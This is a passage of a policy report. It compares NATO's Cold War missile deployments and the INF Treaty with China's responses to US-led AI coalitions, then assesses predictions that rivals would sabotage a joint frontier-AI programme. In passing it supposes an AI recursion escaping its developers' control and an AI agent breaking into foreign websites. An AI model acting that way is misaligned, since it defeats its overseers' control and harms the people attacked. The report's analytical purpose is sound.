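Schmidt was concerned about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with several warheads. Colbourn (2023), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, traces the problem to the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited missiles able to reach either superpower but not those able to reach only western Europe. Moscow was therefore free to modernise its medium-range missiles, and in the mid-1970s it began to replace old ones with SS-20s. Schmidt feared that the United States would hesitate to risk its own cities for Europe's,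 and in October 1977 he called publicly for a balance of forces on the continent.

Soviet officials seem to have had a more ordinary reason for deploying the SS-20. They saw it largely as a replacement for obsolete missiles, according to Burr (2009) in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. One Soviet general later claimed that it had allowed Moscow to hold all of Europe hostage, but Burr suspects him of exaggerating in hindsight. The same general admitted that "we did not anticipate some of the consequences of their deployment". This fits the security dilemma well. A State Department analyst told his superiors in August 1979 that Soviet planners saw the missile as insurance for the defence of their homeland, while West Germans were focused on how many warheads could hit their country.

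On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers made the "dual-track" decision. Their communiqué, NATO (1979), announced that the alliance would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead, and withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe. The new missiles would arrive from 1983 unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. All the Pershings would go to West Germany, from which they could reach Soviet territory in 15 to 20 minutes. West Germany refused to be the only host on the continent, so the cruise missiles would be divided among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The United States would negotiate alone and keep its allies informed.

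Moscow had tried to prevent the decision. On 6 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to reduce medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing new. The State Department analyst had forecast that Moscow would make a simple proposal of this kind to rally opposition in western Europe. NATO governments rejected the offer, partly because it left open whether Moscow would keep deploying SS-20s. The West German ambassador also warned his colleagues against appearing to give in to threats.

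A few allies were reluctant. Denmark proposed a six-month delay but found no support. The Dutch government, under heavy pressure from anti-nuclear activists, said it would wait two years before deciding whether to accept any missiles, and Belgium made a more limited reservation. The decision therefore went through with only three of the five host countries firmly committed. Brezhnev's offer may have made these governments more hesitant, but Dutch activists had their own reasons for opposing the missiles.

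Burr also cites a Russian history in which some officials in Moscow saw NATO's decision as the last straw and thought they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. The invasion began later that month. This single account is weak evidence that the decision helped cause the invasion, but it suggests that a rival may respond to a programme by acting in a different region.

### Talks and appeals to Western publics

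Soviet messages to West Germans combined threats with reassurance. One document published by the Wilson Center warns that the new missiles would turn the country into an American "missile launch ramp", unable to pursue its own security policy, and that Moscow would have to take countermeasures. It then mentions the 20 million Soviet dead of the Second World War, expresses a wish for peace, and praises former chancellor Willy Brandt's friendlier policy. Brandt belonged to Schmidt's party, the Social Democrats, so the message appealed to one side of an existing argument within the government's ranks.

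On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan adopted the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its planned missiles if Moscow scrapped all its medium-range ones. Schmidt's government had lobbied for the idea to calm its critics at home, and some hardliners in Washington supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse. American and Soviet negotiators met in Geneva on 30 November, and Moscow did refuse. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* gives two reasons. Moscow would have had to destroy a large existing force in exchange for missiles that NATO had not yet deployed, and it hoped to win through propaganda, with western European peace movements preventing the deployment.

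For a while this hope looked reasonable. The protests against the missiles were among the largest in Europe and North America since 1945. They had substantial support within both parties of Schmidt's coalition, which fell in autumn 1982, partly because more and more Social Democrats opposed the missiles. Belgium and the Netherlands kept postponing their final decisions, so meeting the condition that another continental ally share the burden came to depend on the Italian parliament.

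But Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, was more firmly committed to deployment. In November 1982 he told Reagan that West Germany would take the missiles even if every other European country pulled out. American negotiators offered several compromises in 1983 because allied governments needed to show their voters that the United States was trying to reach a deal. Public pressure delayed some decisions, helped to bring down a chancellor and softened the American position, but it did not prevent the deployment.

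### Did Moscow direct the peace movement?

Some opponents of the movement treated it as a Soviet tool. In 1983 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that a delay would show that the West was susceptible to Soviet propaganda and give Moscow a veto over NATO's military planning.

The claim has some basis. American analysts had predicted the Soviet appeal to Western opinion, and Moscow was counting on the protests. Communists also helped shape the Krefeld Appeal, a West German manifesto of November 1980 that more than four million people had signed by 1983. Its early supporters included Petra Kelly, a leading figure in the new Green Party, and Gert Bastian, a former West German general. Geiger describes the appeal as obviously inspired by communists and somewhat lopsided in blaming the West, but its origins do not show why people signed it or how many of them would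 have protested without it.

The protesters had their own grievances, without any Soviet prompting. Western Europeans had long feared that the superpowers might fight a "limited" nuclear war on their soil, and Colbourn notes that many of them had believed the Cold War was ending. Better relations with the East had been central to the West German Social Democrats' identity since Brandt. Dutch activists were already strong enough to constrain their government before NATO made its decision.

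Agreement with Moscow doesn't prove that Moscow directed the movement either. Many West German activists opposed the zero option, as the Soviet government did, but they did so because they expected it to deadlock the Geneva talks. Supporters of arms control in the US State Department had the same worry, which isn't evidence that Moscow was directing them. Historians still argue about the movement's ties to the East. Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann asked in the title of a 2011 critique whether all roads lead to Moscow.

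The evidence supports the view that Moscow encouraged the movement and hoped to benefit from it, and that communists organised part of it, but not that Moscow directed the movement as a whole. If a hostile government had created the opposition, exposing its role might have ended the protests. Governments facing opposition that had its own causes had to answer its arguments, and the American compromise offers of 1983 were partly meant to do this.

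In 1979 someone suggested that the CIA secretly run its own propaganda campaign about the Soviet missile threat, to prepare European opinion for NATO's deployment. According to Burr, the agency's leaders rejected the idea because it went against CIA policies at the time.

### The walkout, the new Soviet missiles and the 1987 treaty

On 22 November 1983, after a 23-hour debate, the West German parliament reaffirmed its support for the deployment. The first Pershing IIs arrived a few hours later, and the next day the Soviet negotiators left Geneva.

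The walkout achieved very little. The missile debate in West Germany gradually died down, although half of the Pershings had not yet been deployed at the end of 1984. The two superpowers resumed talks in March 1985, and the last Pershings were in place by autumn 1986.

Moscow also carried out its threat of countermeasures by stationing shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23 missiles in East Germany. The missiles increased the danger to western Europe but did not reverse NATO's deployment, and they strained relations within the Soviet bloc. Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty* recounts that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, knew his country would be part of any battlefield and had to accept weapons he did not want.

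In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed far more thorough inspections than earlier agreements had. The Soviet Union had to destroy about 1,000 more missiles than the United States did. The terms were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981.

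Colbourn writes that Moscow's return to the talks in 1985 and the final agreement were not a direct result of NATO's missile deployments. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had made people more aware of nuclear dangers, and Gorbachev was willing to rethink his country's place in the world. Reagan was also a partner who doubted the old logic of deterrence. She accepts that the Pershing II missile's short flight time added to Soviet worries.

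The missiles gave the United States something to trade away, and a treaty to abolish both sides' missiles would have looked very different if only the Soviet Union had any. But Moscow did not resume negotiations until more than a year after the missiles were deployed, and did not sign a treaty until four years after. If a less flexible leader had taken power in 1985, the same missiles might have produced no treaty at all.

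### West Germany's Pershing 1a missiles

West Germany's 72 Pershing 1a missiles, left over from the 1960s, nearly blocked the INF Treaty in 1987. They were an older and shorter-range type than the Pershing II. West Germany owned the missiles and the United States held their nuclear warheads, so neither country could use the weapons as intended without the other. This small-scale shared control raised the question of whose missiles they were.

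When the superpowers moved towards abolishing shorter-range missiles as well, Moscow demanded that the deal include the 72 missiles. The United States replied that they belonged to a third country and had no place in bilateral talks. The Soviet side answered that the warheads were American, and that an agreement could not remove this class of weapons worldwide while leaving them in Germany. Both descriptions of ownership were accurate, and each government stressed the one that suited it.

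West Germany at first refused to give up the missiles. According to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), a defence ministry spokesman said the country would keep them as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, and a member of Kohl's party complained that Moscow had raised the issue only once a deal seemed likely. Gassert explains in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that the missiles were ageing and losing their military usefulness but had political and symbolic value. The prospect of the treaty had already seriously divided Kohl's coalition.

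On 26 August Kohl gave way. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offers to Sweep Away Key Obstacle to Arms Pact* reported that he would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had signed, ratified and kept to a treaty with reliable verification. Moscow welcomed the offer and then hardened its position. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet shift on arms deal* reports that only days later a deputy foreign minister insisted that the Geneva talks must cover the 72 warheads. In early September Washington said that it would withdraw the warheads once Bonn had scrapped the missiles, but would not negotiate about this with Moscow.

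The Soviet government did not insist on the point when the two sides agreed in principle that month, though its negotiators raised it again in October. The missiles and warheads were removed in parallel with the treaty. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* concludes that the treaty became possible only after Kohl's declaration.

Moscow got what it had asked for in substance, but it had to rely on a West German promise and an American statement of intent. The episode shows how shared control complicates bargaining for a rival. Moscow needed both governments, because Washington could not formally trade away missiles that belonged to Bonn, and Bonn could not promise what would happen to American warheads. Shared control also let the partners make a concession while keeping the principle that other countries' weapons were not negotiable.

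### Limits of the analogy

Colbourn warns that the history of the missiles offers no "neat lessons" and no simple framework for present problems. That warning also applies to planning a joint AI programme, because two cases can show that a response is possible but not how often it occurs. Both cases involve the Soviet Union, whose fear of West Germany came from a German invasion within living memory. China may have no comparable fear of a programme that includes, say, Canada and the Netherlands, though Japan's membership could revive memories of the Japanese invasion of China.

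The evidence is also uneven. Much of it comes from Western governments, which recorded what Soviet diplomats told them and guessed at the rest. When Burr published his collection in 2009, the Soviet decisions to build and deploy the SS-20 still lacked documentation.

Above all, both sides could count the weapons. NATO published its planned numbers, 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles, four years before the first one arrived, and American intelligence was finding new SS-20 bases as Moscow built them. Each side also had a fair idea of what one missile could do, but they still disagreed for years about what the missiles were for and which ones to include in a treaty. Governments bargaining over AI might have similar disagreements and also be unable to agree on what each side's models can do. The MLF never acquired a ship, so Moscow did not have to decide how far it would go to stop one.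 The Soviet Union also never attacked NATO's missile bases, but that is little guide to whether a state would covertly sabotage data centres, which could carry a far smaller risk of nuclear war.

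## How has China responded to US-led AI coalitions?

The Chinese government has mostly criticised Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. It has reacted more strongly to American export controls, with threats of retaliation and, in October 2025, with controls on its own exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. China has also founded an international AI organisation and agreed to talks with Washington about AI risks, but Chinese leaders had suggested both before Pax Silica existed.

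### Events from July 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 29 September 2025 | The US extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |
| October 2025 | China announces rare-earth controls, and the two countries then agree a truce |
| 12 December 2025 | The US and its partners launch Pax Silica |
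| January 2026 | The US eases its licensing policy for some chips sold to China |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to hold talks on AI |
| 25 June 2026 | 35 countries sign a US-sponsored statement on AI |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement founding China's organisation |
| August 2026 | Reuters reports a draft US letter asking countries to choose sides |
| 26 September 2026 | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents |
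| 15 November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 16 November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| 17 November 2026 | China threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Reports differ on the date of the chip rule. Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, puts it on 15 November, the day of the San Francisco Declaration. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the government released the rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), published on the 16th, and ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) also say the government issued the rule on the 16th, but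 ETV Bharat says it took effect immediately.

The extra day makes it easier to tell China's reactions apart. A foreign ministry spokeswoman commented on the declaration at a briefing in Beijing on 16 November, almost certainly before officials in Washington released the rule, and the threats came on 17 November.

### China's own organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks at first like a rival coalition formed in response to Pax Silica. When 29 countries founded it in Shanghai, Xi argued that no single country should monopolise AI and called for "a symphony of international cooperation". It had 38 signatories a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

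According to the same article, Premier Li Qiang first proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in July 2025, a year before the signing. Pax Silica began more than four months after his proposal, so it cannot have prompted it. Competition with the coalition may still have influenced how hard China recruited members in 2026, but the public record is inconclusive.

Sajid (2026), reporting for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War* lists WAICO's subjects as governance standards, the coordination of regulation, and help for countries that want to develop their AI expertise. WAICO may therefore give China more influence over international rules. Like Pax Silica, however, it is not a programme to build AI, so it adds little directly to what Chinese models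 can do.

WAICO deals with rules and Pax Silica with supply chains, so a country can join both without a formal contradiction. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have done so. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

### The American letter

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed officials in Washington. In August, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft said that Pax Silica membership was a commitment and could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It urged countries to "choose deliberately" but did not name China.

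A US official confirmed the plan to Reuters, which could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department declined to comment on leaked documents.

The letter appears to be an American response to WAICO. State Department officials drafted it for countries that might be drawn to the Chinese organisation, and it became public a month after the Shanghai signing. It also placed heavy demands on the recipients. Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities, but countries that signed only the June statement had, according to Reuters, agreed symbolically to a "common purpose" with the United States. A person familiar with the US position told reporters that the small overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO showed that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back the Chinese organisation. If that is right,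 the United States had little need to issue an ultimatum.

Pax Silica may itself be partly a response to China. The State Department said at the launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. China had announced its rare-earth controls two months earlier, after the United States decided in September to extend its export restrictions. Each government could therefore present its latest step as a reply to the other's, as rivals in a security dilemma often do. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that each step caused the next.

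### Domestic chips and models

China is also expanding its own AI industry. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as adding that the companies were "probably many years behind". On the same day, Trump accepted that refusing to sell chips to China would encourage it to make its own.

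Those remarks concern export controls, not the coalition. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also focuses on the controls when it cites an Associated Press report that they had helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster. The article attacks the San Francisco Declaration but does not claim that Pax Silica was having the same effect, although that claim would have helped its case.

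The evidence on the chips themselves is thin. Neither Bessent nor the newspaper gave production figures, and each had a policy to defend. Orders for the H200 could also have been low because Chinese companies were renting more powerful American chips in data centres abroad, until the November rule restricted the practice.

Chinese developers have had some success with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to AI Central, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic in June to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and the restriction lasted about 18 days. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models' share of use by American companies rose from about 11 per cent before February to more than 30 per cent in some weeks. The suspension probably contributed to this rise, but so did price, as the Chinese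 models cost roughly 60 to 90 per cent less than the best American ones.

Xi promoted this open-weight technology when he launched WAICO. Yet Reuters reports that his government is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it adopts those limits, the models will be less useful for winning partners.

### Bargaining over export controls

China's most effective bargaining came before Pax Silica. In September 2025, the US extended existing restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a firm on its export blacklist. China's commerce ministry called this "extremely malicious" and promised "necessary measures", as Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*. China followed with its rare-earth controls in October.

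Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to pause both measures for a year, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, then suspended its rule until 9 November 2026. China won this suspension by imposing a restriction that hurt American industry and offering to lift it. The two countries later extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

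At the October meeting, Xi also named AI as an area where the two countries could cooperate. He did so six weeks before Pax Silica launched, so the coalition did not prompt the idea. In May 2026 the two leaders agreed to hold AI talks, and in September they met again in Washington. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House called the wider talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would continue by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

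The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested notifying the other side of incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

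Such a channel could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can manage. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

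Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the official news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account, as summarised in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, also said that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but it did not mention AI chips.

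The White House had not published its own account when CNA's article appeared, so the American version comes from remarks to the press. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

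The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent's goes further than the broad aim of keeping AI under human control. He described a specific commitment on military operations that does not appear in reports of the Chinese account. Trump's own position was also unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, yet he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Until the two governments publish a common text, it is safer to treat the Shenzhen outcome as an agreement to keep working on AI safety than as a settled rule for their armed forces.

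It is also unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. News reports from the summit and the days after it describe the presidents' exchange on AI but do not confirm a separate session between officials. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo said Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

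Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent similarly insisted that the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

### Messages to other countries

Propaganda here means public messaging, true or false, that any government uses to influence opinion in partner states or third countries. China has mainly told those countries that they should be free to work with whomever they like.

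On 23 July, a week after the WAICO signing, China published a position paper on cyber governance. In it, China called on countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty", which it explained as the right to choose their own path in developing technology. China had made a similar argument in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so this message predates Pax Silica.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded to the American letter on 19 August. He said that China opposed taking sides and "camp-based confrontation" on AI, and that every country had the right to choose partners that suited its own conditions (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). State media had already taken up the subject. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quoted Chinese observers who warned that the American demand could split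 AI supply chains. The audience for these statements included the letter's 35 intended recipients, some of whom might resent being told to choose.

On 16 November Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, gave a similar answer about the San Francisco Declaration. She called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings", but she made no threat. When reporters asked whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication about their meeting.

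Some of the Chinese criticism is fair, and Western researchers have made similar points. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists complaints that the coalition is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. The Science and Technology Daily article is more selective. It quotes the Elcano Royal Institute's January judgement that Pax Silica had no implementation mechanism. But the November declaration that the article criticises provides for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, according to the official release reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

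China also weakens its case for open supply chains by restricting mineral exports to put pressure on its rivals, though the same criticism could apply to a government that restricts chip exports.

China's messaging has not visibly stopped countries from joining Pax Silica. By late June its members included the European Union, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and all four were also expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration. China may have had more effect on countries outside the coalition, which lose nothing from its call for free choice and may be able to use it to bargain with both sides.

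### Why the chip rule drew a stronger response

The United States imposed the November chip rule unilaterally. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power. The limit is about the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule.

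On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and had broken understandings between the two countries. He promised "necessary measures". The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, and the rule took effect two days later.

Reports from around 20 November still treated retaliation as possible. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* calls the date a test of China's resolve. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, but that restricting rare earths again would wreck the truce.

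Within two days, China had responded to a coalition's declaration with general criticism and to an export rule with a threat. It had reacted to the 2025 subsidiaries rule in the same way, before there was any coalition to object to. China most likely responded more strongly to the export rule because the rule threatened computing power that Chinese companies were already renting to train models, whereas the declaration took nothing from them immediately.

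American policy gives another reason to treat the coalition and the export controls separately. In January 2026, a month after the US launched Pax Silica, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against licensing certain chips for China with case-by-case review. The US was therefore loosening this control while the coalition was growing. The November rule also had domestic causes. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributed the rule to that scandal.

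The comparison has weaknesses. Xi was about to host Trump, so Chinese officials had a reason to be polite about the declaration and perhaps to delay any retaliation over the rule. Their public statements may also differ from what they said in private or planned to do. And the distinction between the coalition and export controls could become less clear, because the San Francisco signatories endorsed cooperation in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. If they all began to refuse the same exports, the coalition would affect China directly.

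Pax Silica is also weak evidence of how China would respond to a jointly governed programme to train frontier models. The coalition has no joint model that might suddenly give its members a large advantage, so China has had nothing of that kind to match, bargain over or sabotage. China may have shown restraint so far because Pax Silica has posed little threat to it.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ETV Bharat reports that one of the bills before the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line for China", which has made clear that it is willing to retaliate on major issues.

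## How might rivals respond to a joint programme to build the most advanced AI?

No rival has yet had to respond to a joint programme that trains frontier models, so predictions are based on argument, mathematical models and role-play. Most published work concerns a race between the United States and China and treats allies as secondary. The most debated prediction is that a state about to fall decisively behind would sabotage the leader's project.

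### The case for expecting sabotage

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predicted that states would threaten to disable any foreign AI project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. They named the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

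The argument starts from the premise that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, because nothing would bind the state to keep it (the commitment problem). Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the technology peacefully.

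Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A country that began one might quickly pull far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, so its allies would have reason to be alarmed too. A partner in a joint programme could therefore come to want the systems switched off, as a rival would.

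Rivals must also notice the danger and be able to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will notice, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology. The two also consider AI projects easy to damage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money away from research.

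If these premises hold, a government that races for superintelligence must expect sabotage and may decide not to race. MAIM is meant to make this threat more orderly. States would agree on what provokes them, allow inspections, and escalate in steps, starting with covert interference and moving to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and then wider hostilities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

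### Would the threat work?

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is sceptical of such deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and others must be able to explain the line beforehand and see when someone crosses it. The other four concern the threat. Those making it must be able and willing to carry it out, the harm must outweigh what the other side hoped to gain, and the prospect of harm must be able to influence that side's decisions.

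Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at recursion, when thousands of AI systems do all of a developer's research. But AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. An earlier red line would forbid much ordinary commercial work, because a model that writes better software is probably also better at AI research.

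Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison only partly holds, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival could miss a recursion or mistake ordinary research for one.

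AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that needs few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Spies who watch a project may also steal from it, which gives its owners a good reason to keep them out. MIRI also points out that the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is circular. It relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when the threat is justified.

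In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes early or mistaken attacks more likely, but say this danger comes from the race itself and their proposals would reduce it. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it implies that without the inspections, a rival might well attack the wrong project, or the right one at the wrong time.

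Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage causes nothing worse than delay, a state that hopes for world dominance may put up with it. The saboteur would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

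Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China would dare to attack. A 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether leading in AI would bring dominance. In 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind, thought it could very likely steal a leading model, and expected that nuclear powers could protect enough of their forces to strike back.

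Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the target continues its programme. The target would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, it would also reveal hostile intentions.

The critics' arguments weaken the claim that MAIM would keep the peace more than they weaken the prediction that rivals would try sabotage. In the worked example earlier in this report, a year's delay was worth 80 to the rival whether or not it deterred anyone, so cheap, covert interference is plausible even if it wouldn't stop the project. An open attack on American data centres is much less likely.

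Forethought's plan spreads the computing over several countries, so an attacker would have to strike all of them to stop the project and might end up in conflict with all of them. But a rival that gained control of one of the founders' kill switches might be able to stop the project without a military attack.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who support one. They assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They don't claim that either assumption is true.

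On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the project to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but its construction, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security would make it harder for rivals to keep up cheaply by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

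The winner would also be in danger. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. And the few people who did control it would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones. Shared control is partly meant to deal with that danger, but it does nothing to reassure a rival outside the programme.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices:

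| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

The numbers come from their table, which has to be read with the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text.

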